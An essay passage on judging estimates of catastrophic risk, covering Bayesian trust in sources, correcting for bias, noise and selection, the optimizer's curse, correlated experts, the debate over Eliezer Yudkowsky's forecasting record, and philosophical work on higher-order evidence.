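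The drop in trust is so large partly because the model assumes a reliable source is never wrong. If "reliable" meant right nine times out of ten, trust would fall to 0.18 instead of 0.02. But the reader would still be using his own opinion to judge a source that might have corrected that opinion.

The reader can make things worse by carrying his reduced trust forward to more reports about the same hazard. Merdes and colleagues examine a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. People usually apply it to one report at a time, updating both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source before the next. Suppose the reader starts at 1% for a serious hazard and with the level of trust used in Merdes and colleagues' simulations, expecting the source to be right two-thirds of the time but unsure of this. After three separate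 warnings from the same source, his estimates are 2.0%, 2.0% and 1.4%. The estimate falls after the third warning because he now expects the source to be wrong more often than right, so he treats the warning as a sign of safety.

If he had considered all three warnings together, using his original trust in the source, he would have reached 3.9%. The shortcut goes wrong because it treats the seriousness of the hazard and the quality of the source as unrelated. If the hazard is serious, the warnings show that the source is good. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* argues that groups drift apart when people judge sources by their own expectations and allow that a source may be systematically biased.

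Merdes and colleagues simulated people who received ten reports from one source and had no record of its accuracy. Those who kept adjusting their trust in the source ended up about as close to the truth as those who fixed it at two-thirds. Those who began with a strong and accurate prior practically ignored the reports. The researchers conclude that neither model provides a way to work out how reliable a source is without a record of its past successes.

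A reader should therefore base his trust on forecasts he can check, where there are any, and rely much less on whether the estimator agrees with him. If a report lowers his trust in the estimator, he also shouldn't use the lower trust to discount that same report. In the example with a prior of 0.2, the posterior of 0.43 already allows for the director's possible unreliability. Repeating the calculation with trust of 0.29 would give 0.31, but it would count the reader's surprise twice.

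### Correcting for bias and noise

So far the director has said only "high" or "low". When she gives a number, the reader needs to distinguish bias, which pushes her estimates in one direction, from noise, which scatters them in both. He should subtract any known bias from the estimate, and correct for noise by moving the estimate part of the way towards his prior, which statisticians call shrinking.

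The discount is easiest to calculate in log-odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1:9, and the base-10 logarithm of 1/9 is −0.95. Each step of 1 on this scale multiplies the odds by ten. Adjusting the odds instead of the probability also prevents absurd results. If an estimator's odds are three times too high, an estimate of 10% becomes 3.6%, which is close to dividing by three. But an estimate of 90% becomes 75% rather than 30%, because the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1.

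To shrink an estimate, the reader needs to say how uncertain he is and how noisy the director is. Suppose his prior centres on 1%, with a standard deviation of one step, and her errors also have a standard deviation of one step. This is not an extreme amount of noise, given that the AI experts' answers titotal described ranged over ten orders of magnitude. The weight on her estimate is

w = (prior variance) / (prior variance + noise variance) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

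If she also has a record of odds three times too high, the whole correction is as follows.

| Step | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Director's estimate | −0.95 | 10% |
| After subtracting the bias (log 3 = 0.48) | −1.43 | 3.6% |
| Reader's prior | −2.00 | 1% |
| Halfway between the last two | −1.71 | 1.9% |

The order of the two corrections matters. Someone who shrank her estimate first and then subtracted the full bias would get 1.1%, which is too low because shrinking had already removed half of the bias.

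If her errors had a standard deviation of two steps, the weight on her estimate would be 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the result would be about 1.3%. If the reader suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, he can only treat her estimate as noisier and give it less weight.

These results are middle values, and the reader shouldn't bet on them directly. Someone whose prior centres on 1%, but who thinks the right figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, should put the overall chance of catastrophe at nearly 6%, because the higher possibilities raise the average much more than the lower ones reduce it. So a reader can't justify ignoring a hazard by saying that his best guess is low and very uncertain.

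### Selection without bad motives

Suppose many people honestly assess a hazard, and their estimates scatter around odds of 1 to 316, a probability of about 0.3%. On the log-odds scale the centre is −2.5, and the standard deviation is again one step. Only the tenth with the highest estimates are worried enough to enter the field and publish. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the centre, so their average is

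−2.5 + 1.755 = −0.745,

which means odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 15%. Even the least worried person in the field says nearly 6%. A survey of the field would find general agreement that the danger is considerable, though most people who looked into it thought it was below 1%.

If the published estimates are high only for this reason, the reader can subtract 1.755 to get back to 0.3%, but only if they know how strong the selection was. If the more worried half of people had entered the field, instead of the most worried tenth, its estimates would centre on about 2%. Nobody has counted the people who looked into extinction, decided it was unlikely and went back to other work.

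The correction is wrong if people who enter the field know more. Perhaps a tenth of biologists have read accident reports that justify an estimate of 15%, and they took up the subject because of them. Subtracting 1.755 would then discard the best evidence available. If knowledge explained half of the gap and selection on noise explained the rest, the reader should subtract only 0.88, which leaves an estimate of 2.3%.

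One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at people who study a hazard they did not choose. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament came close to doing this. Their estimates did not converge with the specialists', which is some evidence for selection, because any knowledge the specialists could share should have narrowed the gap. But specialists' judgment may rest on experience that is hard to pass on in writing.

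### The optimizer's curse

Selecting among hazards causes a similar problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, presents their example of three options that are all truly worth zero. Errors make some look better than others, and whichever looks best has probably been overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the average overestimate as about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about 2 for thirty. If the errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, these are overestimates of about sevenfold and a hundredfold. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction confirms that the effect is weaker when the options' true values differ a lot.

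titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied this to lists of threats to humanity. In titotal's simulation, a researcher evaluates 100 threats and picks the one that looks worst. The true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million, and threats become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in danger. The researcher's errors have a standard deviation of a factor of 100. In a typical run, the top threat looked about 60,000 times as dangerous as it was. With only ten threats, the overestimate was still about a thousandfold.

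A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the choice of inputs fully explained the result. The true dangers differed by a factor of only about 100, while the errors spanned eight orders of magnitude. titotal then tried smaller errors and a power law with more large threats. The typical overestimate fell to somewhat over a hundredfold, which is still large but several hundred times smaller than the figure in the title.

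The two sets of inputs also imply very different chances that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. The chance is only about 0.1% with titotal's original power law, but about 27% with the milder one and the same minimum. Another commenter, Jack_S, was therefore right that the original model excludes very dangerous threats almost by assumption. titotal admitted that the power law was the weakest part of the argument, since nobody has data on how often different hazards cause human extinction. The simulation is a good reason to expect some exaggeration in the top estimates, but a reader can't use it to work out what to divide them by.

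Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, giving the estimate more weight the more accurate it is likely to be. This is the same shrinking as before, so a reader who has already shrunk an estimate properly should not reduce it again because it came top of a list. Finding a prior is the difficult part. In the same discussion, Jim Buhler pointed out that someone comparing health charities knows how effective they usually are, and can be suspicious of one that looks far better than the rest. Someone assessing a new threat to humanity has a much less clear idea of what it should resemble.

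The curse affects the size of an estimate more than its ranking if all the estimates are equally noisy, because the threat that looks worst is still the one most likely to be worst. But this changes when some estimates are noisier than others. titotal simulated 50 well-understood threats with errors of about a factor of ten and 50 speculative ones with errors of about a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. So a reader who sees AI listed far above nuclear war should ask how much more uncertain the AI estimate is before concluding that AI is the greater danger.

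### Twenty estimators with the same background

Averaging several estimates reduces noise, but only the part that the estimators don't share. If n people are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. For 20 people with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. With a correlation of 0.1 it would be 6.9. However many people join, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.5.

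We can put this into the earlier calculation. The reader's prior centres on 1%, each estimator's errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and no estimator has a known bias.

| Who says 10% | Effective number | Weight on their average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0.50 | 3.2% |
| 20 people, correlation 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 4.6% |
| 100 people, correlation 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.66 | 4.7% |
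| 20 independent people | 20 | 0.95 | 9.0% |

People who study human extinction have much in common. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that one "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines the hope that technology will let people become something better than human, the view that we should maximise total well-being, and a strong concern for the distant future. Cremer and Kemp, who have themselves worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, also say that the field's sources of money overlap. By December 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and more than $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the 2024 version of their argument, Cremer and Kemp note that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco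 Bay Area.

These facts make it likely that the estimators share some errors, but we can't calculate r from them. Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise the field's values and methods, and they say that being unrepresentative doesn't make its philosophy wrong. Some of what they describe affects the meaning of an estimate more than its accuracy. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which people live well for a billion years but technology stops advancing. Estimators who use that definition will give higher numbers than people who are thinking only of extinction, even if neither group is mistaken.

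titotal and Jack_S disagree about how much the errors are shared in the case of AI. titotal thinks that a few early writers may have overestimated the danger and passed the mistake on through a closely connected community. Jack_S replies that people from different intellectual traditions, including Geoffrey Hinton and researchers in China, came to worry about AI on the merits of the arguments. If titotal is right, r is high and later estimates add little. If Jack_S is right, r is lower and the number of worried experts is better evidence. But people who have judged the same arguments separately can still share an error if the arguments leave something out.

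A reader can't work out r from how closely the estimators agree. People may agree about a hazard because they have all judged it correctly, just as good thermometers agree on the temperature. Wide disagreement doesn't show that r is low either, since people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred may all be at least ten times too high. The best evidence would come from questions with known answers, which would show whether people from the same background tend to err in the same direction. The specialists and superforecasters differed widely about extinction, but both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

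If r is 0.5, adding 80 more people from the same background to the original 20 raises the effective number from 1.9 to 2.0. Adding one equally well-informed outsider instead, whose errors are independent of theirs, raises it to 2.9.

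## The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record

The pandemic director is invented, but people have argued in much the same way about Eliezer Yudkowsky. In April 2022, he published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. He urged people to "die with dignity", by which he meant doing whatever most improves the odds of survival, however poor they are. That June, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that readers should defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

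Garfinkel took the danger seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, at a few percent this century, and he recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. But Yudkowsky's essay had alarmed many people while offering few new arguments, so Garfinkel suspected they were relying on Yudkowsky's word. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Yudkowsky had already published hundreds of thousands of words of argument, and that readers could have had those arguments in mind.

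### Failed forecasts and disputed ones

Garfinkel gave five examples of forecasts from Yudkowsky's earlier work. He thought two had clearly failed. The other three concerned questions that were still open, and he judged only that Yudkowsky had been too confident about them.

| What Yudkowsky claimed | When | Garfinkel's verdict in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010 and by default cause extinction | 1999 or earlier | Failed |
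| His own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Failed |
| A small team with little computing power would build an AI that suddenly took over the world | 2008 | Overconfident, and very likely to fail |
| The early arguments for AI risk justified a chance of doom of around 50% | Early 2010s | Overconfident |
| Theorems about rational choice strongly support the case for AI risk | 2016 | Overconfident, if later criticism is right |

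Even the two failures need qualification. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he last revised the nanotechnology essay, and Bensinger says he wrote most of it at 17. Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject, also expected the technology within about 15 years. The 2001 forecast ranged from 2005 to 2020, and Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, pointed out that Yudkowsky had called it only a guess.

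Another commenter under Garfinkel's post objected that survival can't count against a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to see it come true. Someone replied with a story about two prisoners, one of whom is sure that a device in their room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, the other prisoner should doubt that it is a bomb. The reply seems right, and in Yudkowsky's case the technology that he expected to cause extinction had not even arrived.

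The third example comes from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who would find deep insights and write an AI able to improve its own code. He argued that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and that a small change in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data. Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons far too weak for such an extreme prediction, and thought that a decade of progress through larger models and more data was evidence against it.

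A failed forecast counts against a forecaster whatever the reader thinks about AI, but whether the disputed examples count against Yudkowsky depends on the reader's views about AI. Habryka thought progress probably would be sudden, found the arguments from rational choice strong, and put the chance of doom above 50%, so he thought Yudkowsky had probably been right in the last three rows. If a reader counts them as errors because he thinks the risk is small, and then uses them to discount Yudkowsky's estimate, he is arguing in a circle, which Vavova's principle rules out.

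People can still be overconfident about something true. Bensinger gave the example of someone who is 99.9999999% sure that a coin will land heads. Even if it does, we should think he reasons badly. But we can say so only because we know how much evidence anyone could have had about the coin. With AI, people also disagree about how much evidence anyone could have.

### What chosen examples can show

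Garfinkel described his examples as "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He justified the choice by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. A commenter compared this to hiring an investigator to list every bad thing done by Alice, a woman famous for her goodness. Everyone has done some bad things, so if the list is shorter than we expected, we should think better of her.

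The way someone finds failures makes a large difference to what they show. Suppose a good forecaster's bold predictions fail half the time and a poor forecaster's fail nine times in ten. If we draw two predictions at random and both have failed, the likelihood ratio in favour of the poor forecaster is

0.9² / 0.5² = 0.81 / 0.25 = 3.2.

A critic who searches through twenty predictions for two failures will almost certainly find them, whether or not the forecaster is reliable. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the two failures are almost no evidence about the forecaster's reliability.

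Garfinkel's examples are stronger evidence if they come from a small group, because a critic then has little room to choose among them. He first planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. A person has only a few such guiding beliefs, so these would form a small group. But Garfinkel realised he couldn't show that the beliefs in his examples were the main ones, and he dropped the claim. Another commenter noted that both clear failures came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career.

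Habryka compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay, and listed some of his own teenage opinions, such as the belief that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that few young people conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then devote years of work to preventing it. The old forecast also closely resembles the present one. This is a good reply to the charge that the example is irrelevant, but it doesn't show how much Yudkowsky in his forties still resembles himself at 20.

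### Ngo's defence of original thinkers

The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejected both Garfinkel's method and his conclusion. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. He argued that others have no such embarrassing record largely because they have made no big claims, and that they often made none because they couldn't have come up with the early insights themselves. He considered predicting the weather or next year's events a poor comparison. In a comment under Garfinkel's post, he wrote that people who open up a new subject can't avoid a mixed track record.

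On this view, critics who count visible errors will favour people who keep quiet. Someone who makes forty large claims and gets half of them right has twenty errors, while someone equally accurate who makes only two claims has one. Hindsight makes this worse, because old insights now look obvious and we forget how many foolish things we would have said in the pioneer's place.

Ngo also thought that readers mostly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously, since there are too many to examine. For that purpose, being right about the general direction matters more than giving exact probabilities. Many effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's view over the previous decade, and Ngo found this much more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list.

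He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he wanted readers to correct for this and then give the corrected view considerable weight, instead of preferring cautious people with few ideas of their own. Cautious people may seem well calibrated because they have already averaged in everyone else's opinions, so readers who defer to them are largely deferring to people who defer to others. Yudkowsky may be reporting what his own arguments imply, before allowing for the chance that his critics are right.

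According to Ngo, many decisions hardly depend on the exact number. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend working on its safety, and so will someone who gives it 90%. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied with the example of a donor who wants to prevent a disease from causing human extinction. The donation helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. If AI has a 50% chance of doing so, the donation loses half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the donation loses all but a ten-thousandth of its value.

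Another participant thought the 99.99% applied only if no "miracles" happened, and guessed that Yudkowsky's overall figure was about 95%. At 95%, the donation would keep a twentieth of its value, 500 times as much as at 99.99%. So a donor has to find out what the number covers before deciding how far to trust its author. Ngo's advice suits researchers looking for ideas to work on, but donors choosing between hazards do need the number.

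### Originality and calibration

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but said that whether his probabilities deserved unusual weight was a separate question. The first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have often thought about their subject longer than anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them. But they may also be attached to their theories, and they may have been early because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

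The writer Gwern Branwen objected that many researchers who now give lower estimates would not be in the field without Yudkowsky. If their doubts count against him, Branwen argued, then how far they have moved towards his view should count in his favour. Garfinkel replied with the example of someone who, in 2020, gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but not to near 50%. That person may have noticed something others had missed and still have been overconfident.

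Garfinkel is right about this. The movement towards Yudkowsky's view is evidence that people used to underestimate the danger, but not much evidence for an estimate of 99%, because most of the people who moved stopped well short of that figure.

After the discussion, Garfinkel listed what he would change:

- He would defend his claim about deference properly or drop it. The post had hardly explored how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long study of the subject, and he could have presented it simply as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates".
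- He would explain how he had found the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and later picked the cases that came to mind.
- On sudden progress, he would claim only that great confidence was unreasonable in the 2000s, when its supporters had not yet answered several objections.
- He would add caveats to the example about rational choice, or remove it.

He still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers.

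### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky did not have time to review the post before it appeared. He had already disowned his work from before 2003, and had mocked his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He had also written a series of essays about his early mistakes, but Garfinkel thought they mainly explained why he had taken so long to fear AI, and could find nothing about what the nanotechnology forecast had taught him. Another commenter said that disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from the record. Still, if someone seems to have learned from a bad forecast, that is a reason to expect fewer such errors.

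Yudkowsky did answer a similar criticism. A month before Garfinkel's post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) complained that Yudkowsky implied he had an excellent record without having made the forecasts to support it. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus, a public forecasting site, when its users brought forward their date for an early form of general AI by about five years in response to news that had not changed his own view. He had asked what their forecast would look like in another three years, and within a month it had shifted by as much again. In his reply to the criticism, he wrote, "I do however claim it as a successful advance prediction".

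Other users were not persuaded. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the forecast had stayed the same, Yudkowsky could have said he had only asked a question. Another user, artifex, added that a five-year shift within the next three years was likely anyway and would impress nobody. The site's date for general AI later went from 2036 to 2043 within about two months, then back to 2038. Yudkowsky has declined to name years himself because he fears his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. That may be a good way for him to think, but it makes his accuracy hard for others to check.

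### How the forecasts have fared since

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano did make one clear bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it 16% and Christiano 8%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* counts the bet as a win for him. His probability was twice Christiano's, so the result is modest evidence in his favour, though he too had thought it would probably not happen. His figure was also higher than the averages of both groups in the 2022 tournament, where the specialists' average was similar to Christiano's 8%.

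The comments under Jotto999's post mention a registry of bets that showed two losses for Yudkowsky and no wins. This is weaker evidence against him than it sounds, because in one of those bets he had risked 1 unit to win 20, and someone who thinks such a bet has a 10% chance of success should take it even though they expect to lose. In his favour, a commenter recalled that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year, though this example is as selective as any of Garfinkel's.

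The debate with Hanson is harder to judge. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views had held up better overall. Hanson had expected human-level AI to take centuries, and had predicted that AI would use CYC, a large hand-built collection of facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. Language models have since learned from ordinary human writing without relying on CYC. But Christiano thought that a tiny team taking over the world looked even less plausible in 2022 than in 2008, because AI projects by then cost billions of dollars.

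Habryka disagreed. He recalled that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and he expected teams of about ten to keep making leading advances. In 2023, Zack M. Davis returned to Jotto999's post and reported that OpenAI credited nearly 300 contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay close behind the leaders.

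AI progress since 2022 has therefore counted against the scenario of a small team with little computing power, and in favour of Yudkowsky's broader claim that general AI was closer than most people thought. A sudden leap could still come, but AI has already changed many people's work without one, which fits badly with the basement story as Garfinkel tells it. Greater capability alone also does not settle the last two rows of the table, which concern how strong the case was that such systems would be dangerous.

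### What the record says about his number and his arguments

The two clear failures are a reason, though not a strong one, to give Yudkowsky's near-certainty less weight than his long study of the subject would otherwise justify. They are old, and Garfinkel chose them. The later record contains both successes and mistakes, and nobody could derive a correction factor from it. Even if we knew his bias, correcting for it might change little. If his odds were ten times too high, an estimate of 99.99% would fall only to 99.9%.

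The weight a reader gives Yudkowsky's estimate can greatly change the result. Suppose a reader's own probability is 5% and he combines it with an estimate of 99% on the log-odds scale. He ends up at about 10% if he gives the estimate a weight of 0.1, and about 19% if he gives it 0.2. Yudkowsky's track record may justify the lower weight, but it gives the reader no reason to go below 5%.

Yudkowsky's record also doesn't change how good his arguments are. Without settling what he believed in 1999, readers can ask whether an AI trained by present methods would pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and whether anyone would notice in time. Yudkowsky would presumably agree. According to Bensinger, he thinks humanity will die if people leave the thinking to him, because it needs others who can reach new insights on their own.

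### What a fair sample would look like

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* sets four conditions for a track record to deserve credit. The forecaster must register each forecast in advance, word it so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach a probability, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck or selection. Almost none of the examples from either side meets all four conditions.

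Someone could still draw a fairer sample from Yudkowsky's old writing by setting the rule for choosing claims before looking at the results. For instance, a researcher could collect every dated claim about technology that he published between 1996 and 2022, and have people who don't know who wrote them judge which came true. Where he gave no probability, the judges would have to estimate one from his wording before learning the outcome. The researcher would also need to do this for Hanson, Drexler and others who wrote about the future in those years. This would partly answer Ngo's objection, because it would compare rates of error instead of the number of visible mistakes, and would show who had made few claims.

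Such a sample would measure calibration better than it would measure originality. Elizabeth van Nostrand, whose comments Bensinger posted under Jotto999's post, argued that many of the most important problems aren't suited to narrow forecasts, and that people can have valuable models of the world without being good at such forecasts. A thinker could score poorly on the whole sample and still have been the first to raise the most important question.

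## When the doubt reaches the reader's own assessment

A reader who doubts an estimator can study the arguments herself instead of relying on the estimator's word. If she can judge the whole case, the estimator's donors, friends and past mistakes no longer matter. But her conclusion then depends on how well she judges the arguments, and her judgment can be doubted for the same kinds of reasons.

Suppose a reader called Ruth hears the pandemic director's estimate and takes a course on engineered diseases to find out for herself. As in the earlier calculations, the disease is either a serious hazard, with a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, or a slight one, with a 0.1% chance. Ruth starts with a probability of 0.2 that it is serious, which makes the overall risk about 2.1%. After a year of reading she is practically certain that it is serious, so her own estimate is now 10%. Then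 she learns two things about the course:

- The organisers expect a catastrophe, and they chose papers that agree with them.
- A researcher once gave former students the early evidence about old disease scares. They judged 90% of the scares that proved serious to be serious, and also 90% of those that proved slight.

Ruth can still go through the papers, and they still convince her. What should she now believe?

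### A pilot short of oxygen

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a pilot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes Aisha, who is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps strongly support one answer or the other. She does the calculation and correctly concludes that they support her having enough. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs pilots' reasoning while they feel clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

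It would be reckless for Aisha to fly out over the Pacific. Yet her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and the gauge readings have not changed.

The juror who learned about the street lamps had an easier problem than Aisha. He could see that he had been right to believe the witness until then, and he could set her report aside and think about the rest of the case as usual. Aisha has to doubt whether the gauges ever supported her conclusion, and she can only reconsider it with the same brain that may have misled her. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts such doubts with an updated weather forecast, which may show that someone was too confident of sunshine but gives no reason to think they had reasoned badly.

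The doubt also depends on who is reasoning. Someone on the ground who hears Aisha's readings over the radio has no reason to distrust their own calculation. Similarly, the former students' results give a stranger who has read the same papers no reason to doubt his own conclusion. Ruth might therefore give the papers to capable people who haven't taken the course, just as Aisha might radio for help. Philosophers disagree about what Aisha and Ruth should believe if no one else can check.

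### Selected reading and skewed judgment

Ruth's two discoveries raise different problems. *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* (Ye 2022) describes a doctor who learns that a drug has made her bad at noticing crucial symptoms. She may reason well from the symptoms she has noticed and still get the diagnosis wrong, because the drug has impaired how she collects evidence, not how she assesses it. The one-sided reading list creates the same problem for Ruth, because she may have understood every paper she read and still have missed others that would have changed her mind.

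Philosophers on all sides can agree that the one-sided reading list undercuts some of the support she got from the papers. She can find out how much by reading what the organisers left out.

But more reading won't remove the doubt about Ruth's judgment. If she finds the case for alarm convincing regardless of its merits, she will probably reject objections to it even when they are good. The test results, like Aisha's altitude, are a reason for her to doubt her own judgment, and philosophers disagree about how she should respond to them.

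### Matching confidence to reliability

Calibrationists, including Christensen and Ye, hold that people should match their confidence in a conclusion to how reliable they can expect their judgment to be. Aisha should therefore be about 50% confident that she has enough fuel. Ruth should treat her own conclusion as she would treat the director's report. People with her training call a hazard serious 90% of the time whether it is or not, so her conclusion is not evidence that the hazard is serious, and she should go back to 2.1%. If the former students had been wrong about fewer of the slight scares, she could stay closer to 10%.

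As with the director's report, the answer depends on the starting point. The figure of 50% is right for Aisha only if she had no other reason to expect too much or too little fuel.

Calibrationists can point out that Aisha might otherwise argue that the gauges support her having enough fuel, that she concluded exactly that, and that hypoxia therefore can't have affected her. A pilot who had miscalculated could say the same just as confidently. To prevent this, many calibrationists require independence, which means that people must set aside the reasoning in question when they assess how reliable it is. Ye compares evidence to a knife. Someone with good reason to think her hands are about to shake shouldn't use a perfectly good knife, even if that expectation later proves mistaken.

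But setting the reasoning aside also seems to discard good evidence. Suppose Tom took the same course about a different hazard and also went from 2.1% to 10%, but his papers don't support that conclusion, while Ruth's do. Calibrationists would return both of them to 2.1%. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues against this approach, which he describes as treating judgments as if they screened off evidence, so that Ruth's papers no longer matter once we know what she concluded.

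Another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, objects that independence makes it too easy to be rational. Tom could misread everything, learn about the test, go back to 2.1% and count as rational despite all his mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen replies that someone who did every step properly is still more rational than someone who didn't. This is a reason to think better of Ruth than of Tom, but her estimate still doesn't reflect what is in her papers.

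Calibrationism can also give its supporters some reason to doubt the judgment that led them to accept it, because many able philosophers reject the view. Adam Elga answers that such a principle has to be exempt from the doubts it raises. Christensen thinks instead that people should keep following the right principle even when they have reason to doubt it.

Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, mentions the wider worry that evidence of bias and disagreement is so common that people might have to give up a great many beliefs. The danger is smaller if, as Vavova holds, people need to revise a belief only when they have positive evidence of error. Ruth has such evidence, but someone who knows only that courses can influence people doesn't.

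### Following the evidence despite the doubt

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson hold that Aisha should remain confident that she has enough fuel, because her evidence supports it. In the clearest case, her readings logically guarantee that she has enough. Learning her altitude doesn't remove any of those readings, so her evidence still guarantees this. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, Aisha would violate that requirement by following a principle on which she should suspend judgment.

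The rule "believe what your evidence guarantees" could be given an exception, such as "unless you have reason to think you have reasoned badly". In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013), Lasonen-Aarnio argues that accepting this kind of doubt leads to a puzzle. A person can also have reason to think she has misapplied the rule with the exception, so it needs a further exception, and so on. To stop the series, we have to accept some rule that no doubt about the reasoner can defeat. But if such rules exist, the original one might as well be among them. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee replies that Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument does not apply to some theories of how such doubts work.

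If Lasonen-Aarnio is right, Ruth should keep her 10%, because the papers she read support it. She should also believe that someone like her has probably misread those papers, because the test results support that. She would then have to say something like "the danger is 10%, but I have no good reason to trust the reading that led me to think so".

Such a combination leads to strange behaviour. Whiting imagines a detective who believes that a butler is innocent, but also believes that this belief is irrational. The detective decides to release the butler and advises his colleagues to prevent the release. Ruth might similarly donate her savings to disease prevention while asking her bank to refuse the payment.

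Sophie Horowitz raises a further problem. If Aisha could keep trusting her calculations, she could do twenty of them at high altitude, note that each answer agrees with what she now believes, and conclude that she has an excellent record. Ruth could seem to confirm her judgment in the same way by assessing twenty more hazards. Neither would have learned anything about how often she is right.

Some philosophers avoid the odd combination by holding that Aisha should also believe she has reasoned correctly. That makes her beliefs consistent, but she would be relying on her calculation to dismiss a serious risk of hypoxia, when that risk is the reason to doubt the calculation.

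Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that something is wrong with Aisha if she carries on regardless. She thinks Aisha's belief fits her evidence, but that keeping it shows a habit of ignoring warnings, which will often lead her into error. Christensen thinks Aisha should lower her confidence, but accepts that even this best response may violate some epistemic ideal.

Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is most persuasive for calculations, where the evidence clearly supports one answer, and less persuasive for most catastrophe estimates. Ruth's case is unusually clear-cut because her papers show whether a hazard is serious, and the figure of 10% follows from that. When the evidence doesn't settle whether a premise deserves 40% or 50%, as in Carlsmith's report on AI, a reader can't defend her own figure by saying the evidence supports it.

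### Kelly's middle position

Kelly now defends a "total evidence" view, which gives weight both to the original evidence and to the evidence about how well someone has assessed it. Feldman (2009) similarly thinks that people should believe what their evidence as a whole supports, and that evidence about the evidence can often profoundly change what the whole supports.

On this view, Ruth should lower her estimate from 10%, but not as far as 2.1%, because her papers are good and still give her some reason for a higher figure. Tom should return to 2.1%, because his papers never gave him a reason to leave it. The following table assumes that Ruth has dealt with the one-sided reading list and that only the doubt about her judgment remains.

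| Position | Ruth, whose papers support 10% | Tom, whose papers don't |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrationism | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson | 10% | 2.1% |
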